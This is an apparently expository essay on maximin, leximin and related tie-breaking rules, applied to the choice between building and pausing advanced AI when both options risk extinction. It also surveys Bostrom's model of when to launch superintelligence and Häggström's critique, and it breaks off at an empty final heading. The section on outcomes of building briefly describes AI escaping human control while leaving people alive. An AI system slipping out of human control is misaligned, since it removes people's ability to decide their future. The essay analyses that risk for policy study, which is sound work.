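# Leximin and tie-breaking when every option's worst case is catastrophic

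## Why maximin is silent when every option could end in extinction

Maximin is a rule for choosing between options when the chooser knows the possible outcomes but not how likely they are. The chooser compares the worst possible outcome of each option and takes the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Statisticians took up the rule in the 1940s, and economists and philosophers followed. Writers on environmental and health policy have since used it to make the slogan "better safe than sorry" precise enough to apply.

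If the worst outcomes of all the options are equally bad, maximin gives no reason to choose one option over another. Leximin, short for "lexicographic maximin", breaks such ties by comparing the second-worst outcomes, then the third-worst, and so on.

In everyday choices, two options seldom have exactly the same worst case. This is much more likely when the worst case is human extinction, since more than one option may lead to it. The choice between building advanced AI and pausing its development is an example. Some people want to pause because they fear that humans could lose control of very capable systems and die out as a result. But a controllable AI might avert another hazard that would otherwise wipe out humanity. If both building and pausing could end in extinction, they have the same worst outcome.

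### Options, states and outcomes

Decision theorists represent such a choice as a table. Each row is an option the chooser can take, and each column is a state, which is one complete way the world might be that the chooser does not control. Each cell gives the outcome of taking that option in that state. Formally, an option is a list of outcomes, one for each state.

A state must be complete enough to determine the outcome of both options. "AI cannot be controlled" is not a complete state, because it leaves open what would happen during a pause. A complete state must specify both whether advanced AI can be controlled and whether some other hazard would kill everyone in a world without it. Each question has two possible answers, so there are four states.

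| | State 1: AI cannot be controlled; another hazard strikes during a pause | State 2: AI cannot be controlled; no other hazard | State 3: AI can be controlled; another hazard strikes that AI would have averted | State 4: AI can be controlled; no other hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Here 0 stands for extinction, 10 for a future in which humanity survives with AI under control, and 6 for a future in which it survives without advanced AI. In state 1 everyone dies whether humanity pauses or builds, though from different causes. Pausing saves humanity in state 2, and building saves it in state 3. In state 4 humanity survives either way, but building is better.

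These numbers are stipulated, and only their order matters. Replacing 0, 6 and 10 with 0, 1 and 2, or with 0, 999 and 1,000, would make no difference to maximin. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* points out, maximin requires only that the chooser be able to tell, for any two outcomes, which is better or whether they are equally good. Some rival rules require more. Minimax regret, for instance, subtracts one outcome's value from another's, so the size of the gaps must be meaningful.

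The order is also a stipulation. Someone who thinks a future without advanced AI is better than one with it would swap the 6s and the 10s. Anyone who thinks some futures are worse than extinction would need a number below 0 for them.

The table contains no probabilities. The chooser can list the states but cannot say how likely any of them is. The economist Eric Maskin calls this "complete ignorance" in *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, but other writers use the terms differently. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, calls it "Knightian uncertainty", after the economist Frank Knight, and keeps "ignorance" for the harder case in which people cannot even list what might go wrong.

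Many economists have denied that anyone is ever in complete ignorance, arguing that people's choices reveal the probabilities they implicitly assign. Sunstein replies that one could infer such probabilities from his two Labradors' decisions about cars and strangers, but that this would not show that the dogs face no uncertainty. He also doubts that anyone has a basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%. Still, he concedes that complete ignorance is rare in regulation, where officials can often at least put bounds on a probability.

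A different response accepts that the chooser doesn't know the probabilities and, for that reason, gives each of *n* states a probability of 1/*n*. Sinn (1980) defends this policy. Sunstein calls it essentially arbitrary, since such a chooser has no more reason to think the states equally likely than to think anything else about them. Maximin avoids the dispute because it doesn't use probabilities.

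### Where maximin comes from and who uses it

Let *a*(*s*) be the value of the outcome of option *a* in state *s*. Maximin ranks option *a* at least as high as option *b* exactly when the smallest value of *a*(*s*) is at least as great as the smallest value of *b*(*s*), so no other values affect the ranking.

The rule goes back to the mathematician Abraham Wald, whose 1945 work Sinn cites for it. Wald's *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950) treats the choice of a statistical procedure as a decision problem. One of its solutions is to pick the procedure that minimizes the maximum risk, where "risk" means the average loss the procedure would bring if a given state were the true one. Minimizing the largest loss is equivalent to maximizing the smallest gain, so the rule is called both "minimax" and "maximin". Wald also interpreted the problem as a two-player game in which the statistician picks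 a procedure, Nature picks the state, and whatever one wins the other loses. Guarding against the worst case is clearly sensible against an opponent who wants you to lose, but nature is not such an opponent, so maximin needs some other defense outside real games.

In *A core precautionary principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates maximin with a choice between two options. Option A leads to either winning $100 or being shot, and option B leads to either winning $50 or getting a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea of the probabilities and follows maximin chooses B, because a slap is better than being shot, and most people would probably agree. Gardiner defends maximin as a precautionary principle for problems such as climate change, but only under conditions he adapts from the political philosopher John Rawls.

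Sunstein, a critic of precautionary principles, reached a similar position while looking for a part of them worth keeping. *Reconstructing the Precautionary Principle — and Managing Fear* (2005) proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle": when people face catastrophic risks to which they cannot attach probabilities, regulators may do best to identify the worst-case scenarios and choose the approach that eliminates the worst of them. *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006) defends precautions against worst cases under that new name, with climate change as the main illustration. His 2024 article extends the idea to AI and suggests that maximin might justify strong precautions there.

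All of these proposals are strongest when one option is fairly safe. The slap is merely unpleasant, and in Gardiner's treatment of climate change, cutting emissions is expensive but the world economy can afford it. If option B instead brought either $50 or a bullet, maximin would no longer favor any option.

### The tie in the table

Maximin also ranks building and pausing equally, because the lowest outcome in both rows is 0. It occurs in states 1 and 2 in the "build" row and in states 1 and 3 in the "pause" row.

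The tie depends on which states the chooser can rule out. If the chooser could rule out states 1 and 3, so that no other hazard would be fatal during a pause, the "pause" row would be (6, 6) and the "build" row (0, 10), and maximin would favor pausing. Anyone arguing from worst cases for a pause has to assume something like this smaller table. If the chooser could instead rule out states 1 and 2, because AI was certain to be controllable, the worst outcome of building would be 10 and maximin would favor building. Ruling out state 1 alone would not break the tie, because building is still fatal in state 2 and pausing is still fatal in state 3.

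Two options therefore tie whenever each has at least one state that ends in extinction. Maximin ignores probability, so a remote chance of extinction counts as much as a likely one. Better outcomes in other states can't break the tie either. Even if we raised the 10s to any value, or added a hundred states in which pausing goes well and building goes badly, both minimums would still be 0.

### Pascal's wager and the remedy that kills

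This difficulty is older than the debate about AI. Critics of precautionary principles first stated it through a comparison with Pascal's wager. Blaise Pascal argued that a person unsure whether God exists should believe anyway, because the stakes in the afterlife far outweigh anything a person could lose by believing. The many-gods objection is that other gods may exist, including one who punishes exactly those who believe out of prudence. Once that possibility is included, belief carries the same terrible risk as unbelief, so the wager gives no reason to choose either.

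The philosopher Neil Manson used this objection against precaution in his 2002 paper "Formulating the Precautionary Principle", as Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*. Manson found the same three parts in every version of the principle. A damage condition specifies the harm, a knowledge condition specifies how good the evidence must be that the activity would cause it, and a remedy specifies what to do. The most demanding version applies to catastrophic harms and requires only that they be possible. Manson called it the "catastrophe principle": if an activity might conceivably lead to catastrophe, apply the remedy. But the remedy might always conceivably lead to catastrophe in the long run too, so the reason for applying it is an equally good reason against it.

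The social theorist Jon Elster makes this point with an example much like the table above. In *Pascal and decision theory* (2003), he imagines a plausible model of the atmosphere in which humankind dies out unless it drastically cuts its use of fossil fuel. The case for cutting looks overwhelming, since no finite benefit could outweigh extinction. He then asks what we should do if an equally serviceable model of society predicts that the cuts would cause economic collapse, which would lead to nuclear war and then extinction in a nuclear winter.

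One reply is to be stricter about which possibilities go into the table. Gardiner does this by requiring that threats be "realistic", and the requirement has some force against Manson's version of the objection, since a prudence-hating god is a philosopher's invention that a chooser may reasonably leave out. Turner and Hartzell warn that the more evidence a threat needs before it counts, the less the principle can do in the cases of scientific uncertainty for which people wanted it. Screening for plausibility also doesn't help in Elster's example, because he supposes that both models are plausible. For AI, screening breaks the tie only if it removes the fatal states on one side and leaves those on the other. Someone who thinks loss of control is a credible danger, but thinks it fanciful that a pause could leave humanity open to some other fatal hazard, has a reason to strike out states 1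 and 3, while someone who finds both dangers credible is left with the full table.

### Forbidding everything and being indifferent between everything

Sunstein's best-known criticism of precaution sounds like the same complaint. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein (2002) criticizes a strong precautionary principle that calls for regulation whenever an activity might endanger people or the environment, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. He argues that this principle "forbids all courses of action, including inaction". Slow testing of new drugs protects some patients from dangerous medicines but deprives others of medicines that would have saved them. A ban on nuclear power may lead to more use of coal, and substitutes for asbestos carry risks of their own. The expense of a regulation can also cause deaths by making people poorer, because poorer people tend to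 be less healthy. The estimates Sunstein cites range from one death per $7 million of regulatory cost to one per $50 million.

In one of Sunstein's cases, the United States was deciding how much arsenic to allow in drinking water. In the worst case, keeping the existing limit of 50 parts per billion might cause over 100 deaths a year. The proposed limit of 10 parts per billion would cost over $200 million a year, and spending on that scale might, on the most pessimistic estimate, cause as many as 30 deaths. Sunstein's strong principle rules out both limits, since both may kill people. Maximin, applied to those two figures alone, favors the stricter limit because 30 deaths are fewer than 100.

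The strong principle applies a threshold to each option separately and forbids any option that would be harmful enough in some state, so it can forbid them all. Maximin compares the options with one another. In a finite list, at least one option is always unbeaten, so maximin can never forbid every option. Its characteristic failure is to permit every option, which happens only when their worst cases are exactly equal.

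For the same reason, the usual replies to Sunstein do not help with the table. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two: most precautionary principles respond only to severe dangers, and the harms of acting and of not acting are typically unequal. Both are fair points about arsenic or asbestos, but both rows of the table include extinction, the most severe danger on the scale used here.

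Sunstein's phrase for the charge is "no guidance", which could describe a rule that forbids every option or one that permits every option. A threshold rule against any option that could end in extinction forbids both building and pausing, and since the chooser must do one or the other, the rule cannot be obeyed. Maximin permits both, so either choice satisfies it. That is hard to believe as the last word on the choice. Suppose the table had a third row for an option that leads to extinction in every state, (0, 0, 0, 0). Its worst outcome is 0, the same as for the other two, so maximin ranks certain extinction level with building and pausing.

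Hardly anyone would accept that ranking, but a defender of maximin can repair it with only a small change, by adding a tie-breaking rule. The rule applies only when two options are tied under maximin, so it leaves all of maximin's strict preferences unchanged. A defender of the threshold rule cannot make the same repair, because allowing either building or pausing would mean withdrawing a prohibition.

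## How leximin and its close relatives break the tie

Maximin ranks building and pausing equally because it uses only the worst outcome in each row of the table. A tie-breaking rule has to use more of the row. Leximin uses the outcome in every state. The protective criterion ignores states in which the two options do equally well, and set-based leximin ignores how many states share an outcome. The three rules don't always agree, and the protective criterion leaves building and pausing tied.

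### Leximin by sorting and by counting

To apply leximin to two options, the chooser lists each option's outcomes from worst to best, with one entry for each state. An outcome that occurs in three states appears three times. The chooser then compares the lists entry by entry, starting with the worst, and picks the option with the better outcome at the first position where they differ.

Let *a*₁ ≤ *a*₂ ≤ … ≤ *a*ₙ be the sorted outcomes of option *a* across *n* states, and likewise for *b*. Leximin ranks *a* above *b* exactly when there is a position *k* with *a*ₖ > *b*ₖ and *a*ⱼ = *b*ⱼ for every *j* < *k*. If the sorted lists are identical, the options tie. The word "lexicographic" refers to dictionary order, in which the first letter that differs determines which word comes first.

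Once outcomes are sorted, leximin ignores which state each came from. It compares the second-worst outcome of building with the second-worst outcome of pausing, even if they occur in different states. The chooser therefore needs a single scale for outcomes across states, but as with maximin, only the order on that scale matters.

Blume, Brandenburger and Dekel (1989) give a second definition, which doesn't require sorting, in *An Overview of Lexicographic Choice Under Uncertainty*. They find the lowest outcome of either option and count the states in which each option has it. The option with fewer such states wins. If the counts are equal, they compare counts at the next-lowest level, and so on. Let *C*(*a*, *v*) be the number of states in which option *a* has an outcome of value *v*. Then *a* beats *b* exactly when, for some value *v*, *C*(*a*, *v*) < *C*(*b*, *v*) and *C*(*a*, *w*) = *C*(*b*,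 *w*) for every *w* below *v*.

The two definitions are equivalent. Suppose the sorted lists first differ at position *k*, where *b* has the worse entry, *v*. Every outcome worse than *v* comes before position *k* in both lists. Since the lists are identical up to there, they have equal counts at every level below *v* and equally many *v*s before position *k*. From position *k* onward, *b* has at least one more *v*, while *a* has none because its remaining entries are all better than *v*. So *a* has fewer *v*s in total and wins by counting as well. Conversely, suppose the counts are equal at every level below *v* and *a* has fewer *v*s. The sorted lists then match until *a* runs out of *v*s. At the next position *b* still has a *v*, and *a*, whose list is just as long, must have something better, so *a* also wins when the sorted lists are compared.

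### A rule for persons, carried over to states

Leximin began as a rule about people. Rawls's difference principle requires social and economic inequalities to benefit the least advantaged members of society. Like maximin, it can produce ties, because two social arrangements may be equally good for the worst-off. Shenoy and Martin (1983), in *Two interpretations of the difference principle in Rawls's theory of justice*, describe Rawls's solution, which he called the "lexical difference principle" in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). This principle first maximizes the welfare of the worst-off representative person. Among arrangements that tie on that measure, it maximizes the welfare of the second worst-off, and so on up to the best-off.

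The economist Amartya Sen had proposed the same rule in a book published a year before Rawls's. They taught a course on social justice together at Harvard in 1968 and read each other's manuscripts, according to Gilardone's *Rawls' influence and counter-influence on Sen* (2011). Sen (1974) stated the rule for the problem of dividing a cake among *n* people and called it the lexicographic version of the Rawlsian maximin rule. Gilardone traces the short name "leximin" to an article Sen published in 1976. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, point out that most readers take Rawls's difference principle to be leximin, whereas Rawls gave priority to a least advantaged group that includes more people than the strictly worst off.

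An example with workers shows why anyone would want the refinement. In Fortemps and Pirlot's *Conjoint axiomatization of Min, DiscriMin and LexiMin* (2004), five workers rate five tasks on a scale from 0 to 1, and each worker must get one task. No assignment gives the least satisfied worker more than 0.4. Three of the assignments that reach 0.4 are these:

| | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Worker 4 | Worker 5 |
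|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assignment A | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Assignment B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Assignment C | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |

Maximin ties all three, even though B is better than A for two workers and worse for none. Leximin puts C first, then B, then A. The sorted lists for B and C differ only in their highest value, which is 0.8 for C and 0.7 for B.

Maskin numbers the states and treats each one as a person. An option then corresponds to a social arrangement, and its outcome in state 3 to the welfare of person 3. This lets him turn theorems about distribution into theorems about choice under complete ignorance.

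The formal analogy between people and states is exact, but the moral reasons for the rule do not carry over. In an unequal society, the worst-off and second-worst-off people both exist, and each has a claim of their own. Only one state is ever actual, so there is nobody in the second-worst state whose claim comes before that of somebody in the third-worst. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the maximin criterion for equity and the maximin rule for uncertainty "two very different things", and kept his reasons for the first independent of the second. Anyone who wants to use leximin on states therefore needs an argument about uncertainty rather than fairness.

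### Leximin's verdict on building and pausing

Sorted from worst to best, the two rows of the running table look like this:

| | Worst | Second-worst | Third-worst | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Pause | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |

Each option ends in extinction in two states, so the worst outcomes tie, as they did under maximin, and so do the second-worst. The third-worst outcome is 10 for building and 6 for pausing, so leximin chooses building. Counting the states at each level gives the same result. Both options have two 0s, but at 6, the next-lowest level in the table, pausing has two states and building has none.

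Leximin also corrects maximin's ranking of certain extinction. An option with the row (0, 0, 0, 0) is fatal in all four states, while building and pausing are each fatal in two, so leximin ranks it last.

Leximin, however, chooses between building and pausing by comparing the good futures. Both options have two extinctions, which cancel out, so the choice depends only on whether humanity would be better off surviving with advanced AI or without it. Someone who prefers a future without it would swap the 6s and the 10s, and leximin would then choose pausing. Maximax, the rule for extreme optimists that ranks options by their best outcome alone, agrees with leximin with either set of values. Leximin would still choose building if surviving with AI were worth 6.01 instead of 10, because the size of the advantage doesn't matter.

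This is odd for a rule that people adopt out of caution. A defender can reply that once the fatal outcomes balance, only the good outcomes are left to choose by, and ignoring them would treat a better future as no better. The reply is reasonable, but it assumes that two fatal states under one option balance two under the other. A chooser who thought state 2 much more likely than state 3 would have a strong reason to pause, and leximin cannot take that reason into account. Complete ignorance rules out such beliefs, so the objection applies only if the chooser knows a little more about the states' likelihood than the table shows.

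Adding a single state can also reverse the ranking. If building ends in extinction and pausing gives 6 in a fifth state, the sorted lists become (0, 0, 0, 10, 10) for building and (0, 0, 6, 6, 6) for pausing, and leximin switches to pausing. No number of further states in which building gives 10 and pausing gives 6 would switch it back. Sen raised a similar worry about people in a 1977 passage that Gilardone quotes. He argued that priority for the worst-off is appealing when two people's interests conflict, but much less so when one person's interest goes against everyone else's, "perhaps a billion of them". States raise a further difficulty, because the number of fatal states depends partly on how finely the chooser divides up the possibilities.

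### The protective criterion

A more cautious way to refine maximin is to ignore the states in which the two options have equal outcomes and apply maximin to the rest. Barberà and Jackson (1988) compare this rule with maximin and leximin in *Maximin, leximin, and the protective criterion*. Fortemps and Pirlot call it "DiscriMin" and credit it both to Barberà and Jackson and to Brewka, who arrived at it independently in work on logic.

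Blume and colleagues illustrate the rule with two pairs of options over four states. In the first pair, *x* is (30, 60, 10, 50) and *y* is (30, 40, 10, 70). Maximin ties them, since both have a minimum of 10. The options have equal outcomes in the first and third states, so the protective criterion drops those states, leaving 60 and 50 for *x* and 40 and 70 for *y*. The lowest remaining outcome is 50 for *x* and 40 for *y*, so *x* wins. Leximin also selects *x*, because the sorted lists are (10, 30, 50, 60) and (10, 30, 40, 70), which first differ at the third position, where *x* is higher.

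In the second pair, *x* is unchanged and *y* is (30, 10, 70, 10). Now only the first state drops out. The lowest remaining outcome is 10 for both options, so the protective criterion ties them. Leximin prefers *x* because *x* gives 10 only in the third state, while *y* gives 10 in both the second and fourth.

Leximin can break ties that the protective criterion leaves, as it does here, but it never reverses a strict preference under that criterion. If two options have equal outcomes in a state, that state adds the same entry to both sorted lists, and removing that entry from both can't change which list ranks higher. After all such entries are removed, leximin first compares the lowest remaining entry in each list, which is the same comparison the protective criterion makes.

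In the running table, building and pausing have equal outcomes only in state 1, where both end in extinction. Removing state 1 leaves building with (0, 10, 10) in states 2, 3 and 4, and pausing with (6, 0, 6). Both minimums are 0, so the tie remains. Only building ends in extinction in state 2, and only pausing does in state 3. Leximin cancels these two extinctions against each other, but the protective criterion cannot.

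Fortemps and Pirlot prove that the protective criterion is equivalent to a test called "no reason for regret", which Behringer proposed for optimization problems with several objectives. In terms of states, one option beats another if it does better in some state and, wherever it does worse, its outcome is still better than the rival's outcome in that first state. Building fails the test because, although it saves humanity in state 3, it leads to extinction in state 2, which is no better than what pausing gives in state 3. Pausing fails for the same reason with the two states swapped.

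A tie under the protective criterion is also better read as the absence of a verdict than as a judgment that two options are equally good. Suppose an improved pause has outcomes of 7 wherever the ordinary pause has 6. The improved pause beats the ordinary one because it is better in both states where they differ. But building ties with both pauses, because building and either pause are each fatal in a state where the other is not. If a tie meant equal value, the two pauses would have to be equally good, but the improved one is better. A chooser left with a tie will need some other consideration to decide between building and pausing.

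### Set-based leximin

Set-based leximin keeps the sorted lists but records each distinct outcome only once. The chooser sorts each option's possible outcomes from worst to best and compares the lists entry by entry. Pattanaik and Peleg (1984) study the rule as a general way of ranking sets in *An Axiomatic Characterization of the Lexicographic Maximin Extension of an Ordering*.

If the shorter list runs out before any difference appears, the longer list wins. This is sensible because each additional entry is better than everything in the shorter list. In the table, certain extinction has the set {0} and building has {0, 10}, so the opposite convention would rank certain extinction above building.

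There are several reasons for ignoring the number of states. Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001), in *Ranking Sets of Objects*, suggest that this number may reflect only an arbitrary way of dividing up the possibilities. Pattanaik and Peleg give the example of a farmer who expects between 5 and 40 inches of rain in a season and sorts that range into "adequate", "excessive" and "inadequate", though many other divisions would do as well. They add that a full list of states may be too long to work with. Some choosers can't draw up such a list at all, because they know what an action might lead to but not what the result depends on. Ben Larbi, Konieczny and Marquis (2010), in *A Characterization of Optimality Criteria for Decision Making under Complete Ignorance*, argue that these choosers can't use rules defined on states.

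Building has the set {0, 10} and pausing has {0, 6}. The first entries tie and the second favor building, so set-based leximin chooses building, as ordinary leximin does. The two rules disagree on the second pair from Blume and colleagues, where the sets are {10, 30, 50, 60} for *x* and {10, 30, 70} for *y*. Set-based leximin chooses *y* because the third entries are 50 and 70. Ordinary leximin chose *x* because *y* has its worst outcome in two states, but the set lists that outcome only once.

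That loss of information can hide a clear improvement. Pattanaik and Peleg point out that options with outcomes (0, 0, 2) and (2, 0, 2) both reduce to {0, 2}, although the second is better in one state and never worse. The same can happen when the outcomes include extinction. A guarded pause, for example, would have shelters and stockpiles that protect people from the hazard in state 3 but not from the one in state 1. Its row is (0, 6, 6, 6), so humanity dies out only in state 1. Leximin prefers it to building because its second-worst outcome is 6 and building's is 0. The protective criterion prefers it too, because once state 1 is excluded, its lowest outcome is 6 and building's is still 0. Set-based leximin reduces the guarded pause to {0, 6}, the same set as the ordinary pause, and still chooses building.

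## What the second-worst outcomes of building and pausing AI might be

Building and pausing each have two extinction outcomes, which tie, so leximin next compares the worst futures in which humanity survives. So far the table includes only fairly good survival outcomes, with advanced AI (10) or without it (6), but humanity could also survive under a dictatorship or in a world that has stopped developing. People usually mean outcomes like these when they talk about a second-worst case, although they come third in the sorted lists, behind two extinctions.

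### Building: lost control, dictatorship and war

Advanced AI might escape human control and still leave people alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes that it is "far from certain that all humans would die" in that case, and cites Katja Grace, Paul Christiano and Ryan Greenblatt in support. One reason is that keeping people alive might take almost none of a very capable system's resources, so even a slight concern for them could be enough. Their lives might be comfortable or miserable, but they would no longer decide what happened to them. This loss of control would probably last, since nobody would be strong enough to reverse it.

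AI could also stay under human control, but with only a few people controlling it. Rulers have always depended on soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders or change sides. A ruler whose AI systems did all that work would no longer need their cooperation. The regime would not have to weaken when the ruler died, because the systems could keep enforcing its rules. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström reports that Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives concentration of power its own chapter in an essay on the risks of AI. Amodei still wants to continue developing AI.

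The last candidate is a war between great powers. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage from AI has a reason to attack before that happens. Bostrom lists major war among the dangers of systems that fall just short of general human ability, along with new bioweapons and swarms of autonomous drones. A war eventually ends, so if the survivors can rebuild, it may be much better over the long run than a permanent dictatorship, even if it kills far more people. But if the victor then rules the world permanently, the war leads to the same kind of dictatorship, with more deaths.

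Pausing could also lead to any of these three outcomes. Bostrom raises AI-assisted coups when he discusses pauses, because a pause that exempted national security would push AI work into the military, where there is less democratic oversight. He also treats the risk of war as a reason against a long delay once near-human systems exist.

### Pausing: stagnation, lost medicine and enforcement

One way a pause could go wrong, according to Bostrom, is that a short moratorium becomes a permanent ban. A society could procrastinate, postponing the launch each time the date arrives, like someone who resolves to swim but balks at the cold water. Even without such inconsistency, the delay could continue if the people in charge are never very old or very sick, because waiting a few more decades would always suit them, and their successors would have the same reason to wait. Competition would normally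 end such delays, so Bostrom worries most about a single dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

Medicine and science could still progress under a permanent ban on advanced AI, and the 6 in the table represents such a future. Permanent stagnation would require something more, such as a ban that spreads to computing and other research, or a long recession in which people come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources. Bostrom mentions such a recession as a possible effect of a pause but does not estimate how likely it is.

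The most immediate harm from delay is the deaths that AI-driven medicine might have prevented. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, which comes to roughly 620 million over ten years. Only some of those deaths would count against a ten-year pause, because even very capable AI would need time to develop treatments and could not prevent every death. These losses are irreversible for the people who die, but humanity goes on, so they make every future in which we pause and humanity survives somewhat worse rather than adding a separate catastrophe.

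Development might also continue in secret, or move to less scrupulous companies and less cooperative states. This is a path to other outcomes, since a covert project could lose control of its system, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. Tight enforcement would make both less likely, but it needs strong surveillance and control, which Bostrom fears could push the future toward totalitarianism. This danger is greater under a global ban because no country would remain outside the regime.

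Finally, a long pause leaves people exposed to other hazards for longer. The table already includes those that kill everyone, in states 1 and 3, but a pandemic or nuclear war could also kill a large part of humanity and leave survivors. A pause could also make AI itself more dangerous. If chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, lifting it could cause a sudden jump in capability, with no chance for people to adapt to weaker systems first.

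How likely these outcomes are depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading developer slows down while it is still ahead. This needs no new enforcement agency and ends when a competitor catches up. He puts the present lead at "a small number of months", so such a pause can't last long. A government moratorium can last longer, but it brings more risk of militarization and of continuing after it has served its purpose. An enforced international ban could prevent a race, but it has a greater risk of becoming permanent.

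### Bostrom's model of when to launch

Bostrom's paper is mainly about when to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive count. Philosophers call this perspective "person-affecting". It gives no weight to future generations who may never exist, so human extinction matters only because it would kill everyone now alive.

In the simplest version, the choice is between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. He also assumes that with it, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has probability *x* of killing everyone, it increases life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, so *x* must be below about 97%.

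That figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, whereas others have compared it to Russian roulette.

A patient can often wait for a better surgeon, and the next version of the model includes that possibility. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), *m*₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. A person's expected remaining years, if launch happens at time *t*, are

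*E*(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁.

The first term is the years a person can expect to live before the launch. The second is the chance of living to see it, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best waiting time:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching at once is best.

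Suppose the risk today is 50% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. The formula gives a wait of 9.4 years, by which time the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point another year of research would reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But one person in forty would die during the year, and each of them would lose a roughly 81% chance of a very long life. That loss also comes to about two percentage points, so further waiting no longer helps.

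Bostrom then adds other considerations. He discounts later years of life by 3% a year, makes life after a successful launch twice as good, and gives each additional year of a long life less value than the one before. The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* include these waits for the case in which research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year:

| Risk if launched today | Years of life only | With 3% discounting | And life twice as good | And diminishing value of extra years |
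|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | None | None |
| 20% | 8 months | 2.6 years | None | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 80% | 13.8 years | 15.8 years | 11.1 years | 12.5 years |
| 95% | 15.5 years | 17.4 years | 12.8 years | 14.1 years |

The waits depend heavily on how fast safety research progresses. If research removes 90% of the remaining risk each year, none of them exceeds about two years, because the work is soon done. If it removes none, waiting is pointless, and the version that counts only years of life favors launching at once even at a 95% risk. With a 3% discount rate and no safety progress, however, a 50% risk is enough to make never launching the best choice.

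A more elaborate version separates the time before AI reaches general human ability from any pause after it. Bostrom expects a burst of safety progress at that point because researchers will have the real system to study. In one scenario, AI is five years from that point, and research removes 5% of the remaining risk each year until then. Afterwards, research removes risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months and 25% a year for the following year, and then slows down. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years. If the chooser could also speed up the first phase, the best plan would be to skip the five years and then pause for the same 1.3 years.

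The case for a late pause relies on that burst of progress. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes a trade-off. Stronger models may make safety research more productive, and late findings lose less of their value because less development follows them. But waiting leaves people unprotected against earlier hazards. In the paper's model, safety knowledge keeps a fraction e^(−*d*Δ*F*) of its value after capability rises by Δ*F*. If *d* is ln 2, each unit of capability gained halves the value of earlier knowledge. The case for pausing early is stronger when safety knowledge is more durable.

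### What the model leaves out

Bostrom says that his analysis covers only one moral perspective and does not support any particular policy. Häggström doubts that this disclaimer is enough. He calls it a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown the reckless policies his calculations suggest, and he holds Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis while postponing the one that includes future generations.

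Häggström also objects that the model counts only the length and quality of living people's lives, when people have other preferences, including about what happens after they die. He himself cares about future generations. He suspects that if ordinary people were asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for a chance of living to 1,000, most would find the question absurd, and few would answer 20% or even 1%. The paper does argue that concern for children and concern for aging parents roughly cancel out, but that argument covers only people who already exist.

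A reader commenting on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argues that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have staked everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity might have died out long ago. Another reader replies that people do mostly care about themselves and their living relatives, citing falling birth rates. That evidence is weak, because a person can choose not to have children and still think it would be terrible for humanity to end. Bostrom replies that the person-affecting view may be one part of a more complex morality, and that it helps to work out each part separately. This is a fair defense of the exercise, but it also means that the launch dates in the table can't be taken as recommendations.

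Häggström also finds it shockingly elitist that Bostrom does not discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom told commenters that one can study the consequences of a choice without settling who ought to make it. These points can both be true, just as a patient may benefit from an operation that the surgeon still needs permission to perform.

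Even for people now alive, the result depends on what medicine can do without superintelligence. Bostrom calculates that if people became confident that aging would slow by 90% within five years, a 50-year delay would carry less risk of death than a ten-year delay does now, so launching in 50 years might make sense. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if general AI is several decades away, but he gives no probability for it.

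From the same perspective, living people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than those who are healthy and comfortable, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. Bostrom concludes that giving extra weight to the worse off would shorten the best delay. Leximin applied to persons might therefore favour an earlier launch even where leximin applied to states favours a pause.

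Leximin applied to states cannot use most of these calculations, because they depend on probabilities and on the size of the gains. An immediate AI catastrophe leaves 0 remaining years of life, life without superintelligence leaves 40, and a successful launch leaves 1,400. Leximin uses only the order of these values, so it would treat 0, 6 and 10 the same way. If the chooser could rule out other fatal hazards, both maximin and leximin would choose a certain 40 years over a gamble between 0 and 1,400, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a million. Bostrom's simplest model accepts the gamble at up to a 97% chance of catastrophe.

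### Jones's model of growth and risk

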